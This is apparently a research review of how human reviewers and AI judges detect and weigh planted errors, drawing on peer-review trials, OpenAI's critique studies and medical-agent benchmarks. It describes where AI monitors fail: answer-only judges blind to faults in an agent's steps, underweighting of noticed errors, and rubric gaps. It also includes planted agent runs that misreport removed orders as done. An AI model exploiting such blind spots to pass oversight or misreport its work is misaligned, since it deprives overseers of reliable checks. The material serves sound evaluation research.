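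Sun and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting and the lack of a correct caption may explain the new order. The choice of pictures could also matter, since each experiment used fewer than ten, and a change from orange to red would presumably bother people less than one from orange to blue. Language may matter too. Heracleous (2022), in *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, repeated the experiment with English speakers and again found that different kinds of error drew different ratings.

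Individual ratings also varied widely. In 2020, the standard deviation within each type of error was 21 to 25 points, while the averages for the mildest and worst types were only 14 points apart. A ranking based on averages can therefore be a poor guide to how any one person would grade an error.

The students rated colour and clothing-type errors about six points lower when they could see the photograph than when they had only the correct caption, while their ratings for gender and age errors hardly changed. The severity label for a wrong colour therefore depends partly on what the judge is shown.

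Sun and colleagues gave the same task to four language models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the students that gender errors were worst, but they rated colour errors slightly more leniently than age errors, while the students rated colour errors much more harshly than age errors. ByteDance's Doubao came closest to the students' order. It matched that order fully when given only text, and with photographs it reversed only age and type. But its ratings with photographs separated the errors less clearly than the students' ratings did. Three of the six differences between them, including the one between age and type, were not significant, compared with one of six for the students.

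The researchers suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the human brain's special processing of colour, though the experiment did not test this. The models are also no longer current, so the result is a better reason to check a model's severity labels than a guide to how today's models would rank the errors.

Most of these captions contained a single false word, but how much that word matters depends on what the caption is for. Someone using it to find a player in a crowd needs the shirt's colour, while someone cataloguing photographs of children needs the age. Neither experiment gave the participants a purpose, so they had to judge quality by their own standards.

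### What raises agreement

Judges agree more often when there are fewer severity levels, partly because chance agreement is higher. Two people choosing at random agree 20% of the time with five equally likely levels and 50% of the time with two. Chance alone may explain a rise in raw agreement after levels are merged, so researchers should check that a chance-corrected measure rises too. Merging also hides differences that may matter, such as the one between cosmetic and local errors.

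Asking judges for less detail may make them more consistent. Error Span Annotation, for example, does not ask annotators to classify errors by type. The researchers suspect that MQM annotators skipped some minor errors to save time because their task was more complicated. That would explain part of the difference in consistency, though the study did not test it separately.

A definition tied to a decision gives judges something specific to consider. The clinicians' question about diagnosis and management worked fairly well for wrong facts and instructions, but badly for errors that changed how confident an answer sounded. A separate question, such as whether the error could change what a patient agrees to, might have resolved the dispute over the hair transplant.

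Judges also have to answer the question they were asked. The researchers attribute the disagreement over unnecessary emergency care to most reviewers thinking it unlikely to harm the patient. But going to hospital changes a patient's management whether or not it does harm, and 72% of the reviews of these errors answered yes. Some reviewers may have been judging harm and others a change in management.

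Context removes disagreements that come from different assumptions. Two judges who imagine customers with different budgets may disagree about whether a wrong total for the boxes changes the decision to buy, and stating the budget resolves that disagreement. The clinicians often lacked this kind of information because they did not have the patients' full histories. The caption experiments show that context changes ratings, but they did not test whether it makes judges agree more.

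A written description of the error also helps. McAleese and colleagues found that people agreed more about critiques of code when they had a known bug to refer to. Researchers who plant errors can easily provide a description, because they have a record of what they changed. This should eliminate much of the disagreement found among translators, who first have to find the error and decide what kind it is. Some disagreement will remain, since the twelve clinicians could see exactly which words had changed and still split on 36 of the 117 pairs.

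## Do human reviewers catch serious errors more often than trivial ones?

In the largest experiment on this question, reviewers of medical papers reported major errors about one and a half times as often as minor ones. But the experiment did not control for how easy each error was to notice. When OpenAI's contractors reviewed computer code two decades later, the more severe bugs were harder to catch. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers notice an error more often because it is serious.

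### Fourteen errors in a medical paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether short training would make peer reviewers better at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Peer reviewers are researchers who read submitted papers and advise the editors whether to publish them. The team took three published papers, each reporting a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance so that the groups are comparable. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted 14 errors in each paper, nine of which they classed as major and five as minor.

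The 607 reviewers were split at random into three groups. One attended a full-day workshop, one received a self-teaching package, and one had no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training. The second paper followed two to three months after it, and the third about six months later. Two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in counted the major errors reported in each review, and their counts matched closely.

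The reviewers missed most of the errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, put the average at 2.58 of the nine major errors on the first paper, 2.71 on the second and 3.0 on the third. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, gives the figures for minor errors as well:

| Errors in each paper | Average found | Detection rate |
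|---|---|---|
| Nine major | 2.58 to 3.05 | 29% to 34% |
| Five minor | 0.85 to 1.09 | 17% to 22% |

Across the three papers, the lowest detection rate for major errors was above the highest rate for minor ones, so reviewers caught a larger share of major errors than minor ones in every paper.

The trial's main score counted only major errors, and Schroter and colleagues found that adding the minor ones did not change the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers. Minor errors made up less than a third of the errors found, so including them could have only a limited effect, and training may also have affected both kinds alike. The finding therefore does not show that reviewers caught major and minor errors equally often.

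Many reviewers reached the right verdict despite missing most of the planted errors. The errors made the papers bad enough to reject, and roughly two-thirds of reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper. A reviewer who misses six of nine major errors can still give the editor good advice, because one or two may be enough to justify rejection. But when an output contains only one serious error, a reviewer who misses it has no other serious error to catch. At a detection rate of 29%, about seven reviewers in ten would miss it.

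### Noticing an error and reporting it

The *BMJ* figures include only the errors that reviewers reported. A reviewer may notice a minor error but leave it out because it doesn't affect whether the paper should be published. If many reviewers did this, they may have noticed minor errors as often as major ones.

Some reviewers may also have stopped reading closely once they had found enough to reject the paper, as Schroter and colleagues acknowledge. Stopping early would lower detection rates for both major and minor errors, and more so for minor errors if reviewers looked for major problems first. However, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not, whereas early stopping alone would tend to make them find fewer. Early stopping is still possible, because finding more errors also gives reviewers a reason to reject.

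Reviewers may have been more or less careful than usual because they knew the papers belonged to a study and they worked unpaid. A few searched for the original articles, realised that the study papers had been deliberately altered, and looked harder for errors. The reviewers saw no clean versions, so the trial gives no false-alarm rate.

If every reviewer had the same chance of finding each major error, and finding one had no bearing on finding another, the number found per reviewer would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Houghton reports standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9, so some reviewers were probably better or more thorough than others. For minor errors, the same calculation gives 0.8 to 0.9, and the reported figure is 0.8.

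Differences between reviewers show up for major errors but not for minor ones. Careful reviewers may put their effort into major problems, while whether they mention a minor one may depend more on luck. But each paper had only five minor errors, so this is a weak test, and differences in how easy those five were to find could hide differences between the reviewers.

### One major error stood out

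Reviewers found one major error, biased randomisation, more often than any other in all three papers. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance can influence who gets which treatment. For example, a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug might hold that place for someone healthier. According to Schroter and colleagues, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly poor at finding major errors about the study's context.

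This one error accounts for part of the gap in detection rates between major and minor errors. Judging from the figures, about half of all reviewers found it in the first paper. If so, the average rate for the other eight major errors was (2.58 − 0.5) ÷ 8, or about 26%, only a few percentage points above the highest rate for minor errors.

Biased randomisation is a serious error because it undermines the comparison that the whole trial depends on. Reviewers also know to look for it, since random assignment defines this type of study. An error in the study's context may be just as damaging, but finding it can require knowledge of other research. Both count as "major", so the average detection rate for major errors depends on how many familiar ones the researchers happened to plant.

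Detection rates for the same errors varied with reviewers' training. On the second paper, self-taught reviewers found an average of 3.14 major errors (35%) and workshop attendees found 2.96 (33%), while untrained reviewers found 2.13 (24%). By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier performance. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

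The kinds of errors people learn to find may depend on what their training covers. The *BMJ* training taught reviewers how to appraise trials, and they became better at finding major errors in them. In *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, university students in a one-semester English writing course found more surface-level problems in sample texts after training in peer review, and wrongly flagged fewer correct passages. They did not improve at finding problems that affected a text as a whole.

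A reviewer's attitude to a paper's conclusion can also affect how many errors they find. Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report, identical except that one reported that the treatment worked and the other that it made no difference. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They also gave its methods lower scores, although the methods were the same.

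Bias is the obvious explanation, but some flaws matter more when a trial reports no difference. For example, a trial with too few patients may have missed a real benefit, so the flaw casts more doubt on a negative result than on a positive one. A reviewer who mentions the small sample only in the negative version could be responding to its greater consequence there. The lower scores for identical methods are harder to explain this way.

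### Misleading summaries, 2022

Research on planted errors in the kind of material that AI systems produce began later. OpenAI ran two early studies, in 2022 and 2024, with models that are now long out of date. The results for human reviewers are also dated, because people were checking the output of weaker systems, but the experiments show what researchers can and cannot learn from this kind of test.

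In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to criticise summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. For each question, a labeller wrote an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and a model wrote a third. The planted flaws were therefore in human writing. Other labellers then wrote as many criticisms as they could think of, with no time limit. Half of them also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt or edit.

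Whoever wrote each misleading summary checked whether the other reviewers had found the intended flaw. The reviewers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's suggestions. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error. This is reasonable evidence that the suggestions helped, but it doesn't show precisely how much.

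With the suggestions, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the suggestions did not simply lead people to accept bad criticisms.

Labellers graded the severity of each problem they reported, from minor to critical. Most of the extra problems they found with the model's help were minor, with smaller increases in major and critical ones. Most of the model's criticisms were about content the summary had left out.

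The labellers graded only the problems that they found, and nobody knows how many of each kind they missed, so their grades can't show whether people working alone miss minor problems more often than serious ones. Suppose that a set of summaries contains 100 minor problems and 10 critical ones. People find 20 minor and 2 critical problems without help, and 40 minor and 4 critical problems with help. Although 20 of the 22 extra problems are minor, the detection rate rises from 20% to 40% for both kinds.

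The total number of planted flaws is known because their writers recorded them, but Saunders and colleagues did not compare detection rates for mild and severe ones. The 27% figure is the detection rate for flaws designed to escape notice, not for serious errors in general.

Labellers gave lower ratings when they found more problems, even though most of the extra problems were minor. When they reviewed the model's own summaries, they found at least one problem in 54% of them without help and 78% with help, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The experiment does not show how much of that fall came from the minor problems rather than the few serious ones. Ratings like these can be used in training, so small problems may affect a model even if none of them would mislead a reader.

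### Hidden bugs in code, 2024

McAleese and colleagues used a harder task in the 2024 study that introduced CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran a model critic on the altered code and tried to ensure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler for both the model and the research team.

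These planted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs in ordinary ChatGPT answers that an earlier contractor had already caught. Yet people who reviewed the code containing the planted bugs more often left out a clear and severe problem. In this comparison, greater severity went with worse detection, the opposite of the *BMJ* result.

The way the bugs were selected probably explains much of this. The comparison included only ordinary bugs that a person had noticed, while the contractors tried to plant bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. It shows that a severe bug can be hard to catch, but not whether severe bugs are usually harder to catch in ordinary code.

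The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code they reviewed. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code. Even so, they caught fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. After reading some of the reviews, the researchers gave three explanations, none involving the severity of the bugs. The main one was that the reviewers made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular subjects or software libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

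Human reviewers also missed serious errors that nobody had planted. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of which were not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

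The two percentages come from different sets of answers, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Reading a criticism may also persuade someone to mark an answer down. Still, the result suggests that the first contractors overlooked some errors important enough to change a grade.

A smaller experiment came closer to holding consequence constant. Contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed its automated tests and one that failed them. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Every failing solution was equally wrong by this standard, yet the contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. Problem difficulty is not quite the same as bug subtlety, but the result shows that detection can vary widely even when every error has the same consequence.

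### Four separate scores for a review

A single score for a code review would hide whether the reviewer had caught something serious or merely complained a lot. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors answer several questions about each review on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the questions concerned errors:

- whether the review pointed out the planted bug
- whether it mentioned every clear and severe problem
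- whether it contained a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint
- whether it contained a fake problem, meaning a complaint about something that was not wrong

The sum about the boxes shows how these scores work. Suppose that an answer misspells "Delivery" and also contains the planted error 3 × 4 = 14, which makes the total $19. Reviewer A writes only that "Delivrey" is misspelt. Reviewer B writes that 3 × 4 is 12, so the total should be $17. Reviewer C makes the same point as B and adds, wrongly, that a box weighs 3 kg. Clear-cut scores would look like this:

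| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the planted bug | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Mentions every clear and severe problem | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Contains a nitpick | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a fake problem | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The first two rows match because the planted error is the only severe one. If the original answer had also quoted the wrong currency, B would still score 7 for the planted bug but 1 for severe problems. The second question therefore covers serious errors that were in the output before anyone altered it.

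Human reviews contained far fewer nitpicks and fake problems than either model's reviews, possibly because people concentrate on what matters. However, the human reviewers also wrote fewer comments overall, and a shorter review has less room for both trivial complaints and real discoveries. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors as the scorers, who were told to prefer reviews without nitpicks, so some reviewers may have seen trivial problems and left them out.

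The nitpick score also doesn't give a detection rate for trivial errors. It records whether a review contained at least one trivial complaint, and nobody counted the trivial flaws in the code. The researchers would have had to plant trivial bugs as well to compare detection by severity.

Contractors agreed most about whether a review had caught the planted bug. They agreed considerably less about whether it contained nitpicks or covered everything severe, both of which require judging severity. The most reliable of the four scores is therefore the one that doesn't depend on severity.

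### Doctors checking AI-written messages, 2025

A more recent experiment tested doctors on a task close to their daily work, since many now answer patients' online messages by editing AI-written drafts. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the study examined whether the doctors' edits removed those errors. The doctors came from 13 clinics in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*.

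Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately correct errors in AI-drafted patient messages, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Each error was either an objective inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission.

Unedited drafts explain only some of the missed errors. If at least 13 doctors left an error in place and at most nine sent the draft unedited, then at least four edited the draft without correcting the error.

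The doctors also seem to have trusted the drafts more than their results justified. Three-quarters considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Doctors who expect a draft to be sound may check even important statements lightly, though the experiment did not test whether confidence caused them to miss errors.

Biro and colleagues found that doctors often miss potentially harmful errors, but they planted no trivial errors for comparison, so their results don't show whether doctors miss trivial ones more often. They categorized the errors by kind and did not rank them by how much harm they could do, although Medical Economics, a trade magazine, described the missed errors as critical.

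Two other features limit the comparison with the earlier studies. Correcting a message is a stricter test than flagging an error, because a doctor may notice a problem and still fail to fix it properly. The sample of 20 doctors and four errors is also small, so a difference of one or two doctors between messages could easily be due to chance.

Other recent tests of professionals don't answer this question either. The radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues caught omissions about as often as wrong words, but nobody had graded those errors by harm. The teachers in *EduPanel* caught larger scoring errors more often than smaller ones, but the larger errors were also more conspicuous.

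### Separating severity from subtlety

These studies give little reason to expect reviewers to catch an error just because it is serious. The best evidence that severity helps is that the *BMJ* reviewers reported major errors more often than minor ones. But one familiar flaw accounted for part of that difference, and some reviewers may have left minor errors out deliberately. The contractors who reviewed code did worse on the set with the more severe bugs. Subtlety, familiarity and training all appear to affect detection, and no study here measured the effect of severity with those held constant.

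Subtlety alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the *BMJ* trial. Suppose that reviewers catch 50% of errors that are easy to notice and 10% of those that are hard to notice, whatever their severity. A researcher plants 100 serious errors, most of them easy to notice, and 100 minor errors, most of them hard to notice:

| Errors | Easy ones caught | Hard ones caught | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
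| 100 serious | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42% |
| 100 minor | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18% |

Serious errors can seem more than twice as likely to be caught even when severity has no effect, if most of them are easy to spot. If the serious errors were mostly hard to spot, as the planted bugs in the CriticGPT study seem to have been, the same reviewers would appear to do better on minor errors.

A researcher can reduce this problem by planting the same edit in places where it has different consequences. In a medical note, removing the decimal point from "1.0 mg" could cause a tenfold overdose. Removing it from "lives 1.0 km from the clinic" would probably change nothing about the patient's care. Both edits delete one character and multiply a number by ten. The match isn't perfect, because a doctor may know that 10 mg is too high a dose of that drug but have no idea how far away the patient lives. The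 researcher would have to choose a drug for which both doses are plausible.

Changing the reader's purpose avoids even that difficulty, because everyone sees the same text. In the answer about the boxes, the wrong weight matters to someone who has to carry them home but not to someone who only has to pay. If people randomly assigned to the carrying task catch the error more often, its consequence must be the reason, directly or indirectly. The instructions should not mention the weight, because that would show readers where to look. Asking whether the customer can take the boxes on a bus would be better than asking whether they are too heavy.

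Measuring subtlety separately makes it possible to study many different errors at once. A separate group of people could read short passages, each known to contain one error, and the share who find it would indicate how hard it is to notice. The researcher could then fit a model to the main reviewers' results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × severity + c × subtlety

Here p is the probability that a reviewer catches the error, and a, b and c are estimated from the data. If b is clearly above zero, reviewers catch severe errors more often than equally subtle mild ones. McAleese and colleagues recorded severity and difficulty separately, but they measured difficulty by how well people reviewed the code. Using that measure to explain how well people reviewed the code would be circular, so a second group is necessary.

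If members of the separate group find serious errors faster because they care more about them, the subtlety score will include some of the effect of severity. Using short passages and telling readers that each contains an error should reduce this risk, since they then have less reason to choose what to pay attention to.

Researchers can also screen errors for subtlety before the test, as long as they use the same screen at every severity level. They could apply the CriticGPT study's rule, that a model should miss the bug at least once in three attempts, to trivial bugs as well as dangerous ones. The errors would then be roughly equally hard for a model to detect. People and models differ in which errors they find hard, so researchers would still need to check that the difficulty is similar for human reviewers.

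None of these methods can distinguish an error that a reviewer overlooked from one that they noticed but did not mention. One remedy is to ask for every flaw, however small, as Saunders and colleagues did. Another is to show reviewers individual sentences afterwards and ask which ones they had thought were wrong. Some people will claim to have noticed errors that they missed, so the list should include correct sentences too. If reviewers say they had thought the correct sentences were wrong just as often, their answers about the planted errors are very weak evidence of what they noticed.

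## Do automated graders respond to severity?

Automated graders flag some dangerous errors more often than mild ones, but much of the difference comes from what information the grader has and what it is told to check. This matters because AI models now do much of the grading in both testing and training. Doctor-R1, a medical AI agent that Ghafouri mentions, learned from an AI judge's rewards, which included a safety score. If such a judge deducts as many points for a clumsy sentence as for a tenfold overdose, training discourages both equally.

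### Faults in hospital orders

Ghafouri's study, from November 2026, is one of the few to grade planted errors by the harm they could do. It uses MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which AI agents look up test results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Two agents attempted the tasks, and a run counted as clean only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripted runs were added where neither agent had produced a suitable one, for a total of 193 clean runs, 137 by agents and 56 scripted.

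Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs, each with a single fault. The last column of the table gives the average detection rate of six AI judges that were given the whole run.

| Fault | Copies | Final answer unchanged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 50% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% |
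| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 0% | 49% |
| Order removed, often still reported as done | 60 | 72% | 80% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 95% |

Fixed rules, based on the NCC MERP index for medication errors, assigned each fault a level of potential harm:

- **S0:** a departure from procedure with no plausible effect on the patient
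- **S1:** no harm, or a need for monitoring only
- **S2:** temporary harm that requires treatment
- **S3:** permanent harm, a need for life-saving treatment, or death

The level depends on the patient as well as the fault. Failing to order magnesium, for example, is S3 if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL.

A judge might also react to any sign of editing, so Ghafouri made 60 more copies with harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a number. These edits had little effect on the results, which suggests that the judges were responding to the faults themselves.

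All six judges were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them, and they were weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Comparing each fault with its clean version

Ghafouri's main measure is paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

Suppose a judge sees ten faulty copies and their ten clean versions. It flags only the faulty copy in five pairs, only the clean version in one, both in three and neither in one. Its detection rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 40%, and Δ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

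Comparing each faulty run with its own clean version matters because some clean runs look more suspicious than others. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but their Δ for these faults was at most 0.74, so they must have flagged at least about a fifth of the clean versions. They flagged only 6% of clean runs overall, so subtracting that rate instead would have greatly overstated how well they spotted skipped checks.

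### Faults outside the judge's view

A judge cannot detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged. For example, the clean answer about the boxes and version 4, which contains the false step 3 × 4 = 14, both state "The total is $17". A judge given only that sentence may flag both answers or neither, but not because of the error, so its expected Δ is zero however capable it is.

Ghafouri tested this by varying what the judges saw. These results come from judges that had instructions to examine every step:

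| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False alarms | S3 faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| Also the system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

The answer-only judges did no better with a more general instruction, and their Δ was again −0.01 for faults that left the final answer unchanged.

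These judges also scored about zero when the fault did change the final answer. A judge that reads "the patient's potassium is 4.1" has nothing to compare the number with. Adding the record system's replies raised Δ for misreported values by 0.64. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered it by 0.18, perhaps because reasoning that repeats a false value makes that value look confirmed. The study did not test this explanation.

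The last column can easily mislead because it makes the answer-only judges look fairly safe. They flagged 79% of the S3 faults, and 89% with the general instruction, but they could not see any of these faults, which all belong to types that never changed the final answer.

The same illusion can make a judge seem to respond to consequences. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), whose design Ghafouri adapted, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. Some faults led to the wrong refund, and others broke procedure without changing the outcome. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Among faults that did not alter the reply, it flagged 73% of those that changed the outcome and 43% of those that left it unchanged.

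The judge flagged the clean versions as often as the faulty ones, so the difference in flag rate (Δ) was zero both for faults that changed the outcome and for faults that didn't. Its flag rate on clean runs ranged from 0% to 76% depending on the type of case. It appeared to respond strongly to consequence because the faults that changed the outcome were more common in cases it tended to flag anyway. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

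Judges with the right evidence can catch many errors that change an answer. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered a fact in a set of source passages, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Models answered questions from the altered passages, and three recent commercial models then judged the answers against the originals. The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that adopted the false fact, but only 66.7% of those that gave both the true and the false version. They never flagged an answer that used the true fact despite the altered passages. Because every planted fact was chosen to change the answer, the experiment can't show whether the judges would have caught a smaller share of minor errors.

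### Do judges catch more of the most harmful faults?

When the judges in Ghafouri's study could see the full run, they did better on S3 faults than on the rest, with Δ 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.24). But only 12 of the 416 faults were S3: nine overdoses, two ignored laboratory results and one wrong code. Judges found dose errors relatively easy at any level of harm, so the types of fault in S3, rather than their severity, could explain the whole gap.

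The dose faults allow a fairer comparison because the edits are of the same kind and size but differ in potential harm. In nine of them the dose was ten times too high (S3), and in the other nine it was ten times too low (S2). Six judges gave 108 verdicts on these faults, and a detection rate of 93% means that they missed eight. Four of the misses were overdoses, so the other four were underdoses. In this small sample, the judges were no more likely to catch overdoses than underdoses.

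MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, missed four of the nine overdoses. No other judge missed any, including the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. The miss rate for S3 faults averaged only 6% across all six judges, but MedGemma missed a third of them.

A majority of judges also caught only 35% of the 60 misreported values. Of the 39 they missed, 18 were S2, and these were the only faults at S2 or above that most judges missed.

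Ghafouri reports the contrast between S3 and all lower levels, but not a separate rate for each of the four levels. No clinician reviewed the levels, so a fault labeled S2 might belong at S1 or S3. The verdict was also only safe or unsafe, so a perfect judge would flag every fault and show no difference between the levels. Testing whether a judge treats more severe errors as worse requires a score instead.

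### Three ways to let an error through

An error may lower a score little or not at all for three reasons. In version 3 of the answer about the boxes, 3 × 4 = 14 leads to a total of $19. One grader misses the error, writes that the arithmetic is correct and gives full marks. Another writes that 3 × 4 should be 12 but gives the error too little weight. It takes off only one mark in a hundred because the answer is clear and polite. A third grader uses a checklist to check whether the answer mentions delivery, states a total and names the currency. The answer passes every item because the checklist has no criterion for whether the total is right.

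A grader may miss an error, notice it but give it too little weight, or use a checklist that doesn't cover it. All three cases give almost the same score, but a stronger grader or better evidence would help only when the grader misses the error. Underweighting calls for clearer penalties, and a gap in the checklist calls for another item.

Ghafouri found signs that the judge gave errors too little weight. In nine of the 40 verdicts examined that had passed a run as safe, the judge's explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the hospital record. The check was exploratory, so it gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

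AI judges can also disagree with experts about the severity of mistakes that people make themselves. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI judges mark 224 high-school mathematics answers. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 of them. The most common cause, with 26 cases, was disagreement about the severity of an error. The model often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, where the marking scheme gave none. Some teachers do allow such credit, so part of the gap may reflect convention. But when a second person marked 50 of the answers with the same scheme, no mark differed from the first by two points or more.

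### Flawed answers and harmless rewordings

An earlier and larger experiment suggests that graders miss errors more often than they notice them but underweight them. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, built a test called FBI from answers by GPT-4 Turbo. They planted 22 kinds of flaws, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas, in 1,884 copies of the answers. They made harmless changes, mostly rewordings, to another 516 copies. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the grader, gave an altered answer the same score as the original.

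| Instruction | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and explain | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Score with a marking guide | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler instructions worked better, because the grader left more flawed answers' scores unchanged when it used the marking guide. But with the guide, the grader also changed scores far less often in response to harmless changes. Without the guide, scores changed for 46% of answers with factual errors and 29% of answers with harmless changes, a gap of 17 points. With it, they changed for 27% and 4%, a gap of 23 points. The guide also widened the gap for reasoning and instruction following, and narrowed it slightly only for long-form writing. The comparison is rough because the harmless changes were not matched one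 by one to the flaws.

When the graders had a correct answer for reference, Llama 3 70B seemed to be the best, but mostly because it was strict. It gave full marks to no more than 5% of the flawed answers in any group, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewordings.

To check whether graders noticed flaws but gave them too little weight, the researchers had another model read the graders' explanations wherever a flawed answer had kept its score. Some explanations mentioned a mistake, but counting those as catches improved the results only slightly. For most of the missed flaws, the grader neither lowered the score nor mentioned the flaw in its explanation.

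Newer models do better on at least some tests of this kind. In one comparison in *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting AI judges, GPT-5.6 Luna detected 62.9% of degradations and changed its judgement on 6.0% of the edits that preserved meaning. MAWILE and FBI use different materials, so comparing their figures does not measure progress since 2024.

### Errors that no criterion covers

Medical benchmarks often grade answers with a rubric, a checklist whose items add or subtract points. *When Rubrics Fail* tests whether these scores fall when an answer contains a clinically important error. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models selected which of 13 error types suited each answer, and another model inserted the error in a single edit, without access to the rubric. A program checked the size of the edit. A model then checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's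 care, and that the answer still read smoothly. Failed edits were retried once.

A grader scored the original and the altered answer separately, one criterion at a time. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change in score.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16% | 77% | 7% |
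| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7% | 89% | 4% |

Some of the changes are noise. When the same model graded the HealthBench pairs again, 13% moved to a different column. The difference between falls and rises is therefore more informative than the falls alone. This difference is 20 points on HealthBench but only about 3 on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench has more than eleven criteria per question, while HealthBench Professional has about two.

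The next table shows how often the score stayed the same for each type of error. It leaves out failure to ask for missing information, which had only six pairs on HealthBench. The last column gives the share of HealthBench cases in which no question-specific criterion addressed the error.

| Error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
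| Telling an urgent case to wait | 24% | 64% | 86% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 34% | 57% | 81% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 39% | 70% | 74% | 47% |
| Needless emergency referral | 42% | 67% | 88% | 47% |
| Omission | 56% | 76% | 88% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 56% | 71% | 83% | 41% |
| Invented evidence | 66% | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 67% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
| Wrong dose | 69% | 85% | 93% | 72% |
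| Overgeneralisation | 70% | 83% | 90% | 64% |
| Wrong threshold | 72% | 80% | 91% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 73% | 81% | 94% | 79% |

Severity does not explain why HealthBench scores fell more often for some errors than for others. In the study's clinical review, every reviewer said that the wrong doses, the wrong thresholds and the advice to wait in urgent cases could change a patient's care. But the HealthBench score fell for 73% of the answers that advised waiting in an urgent case, 20% of those with a wrong dose and 16% of those with a wrong threshold.

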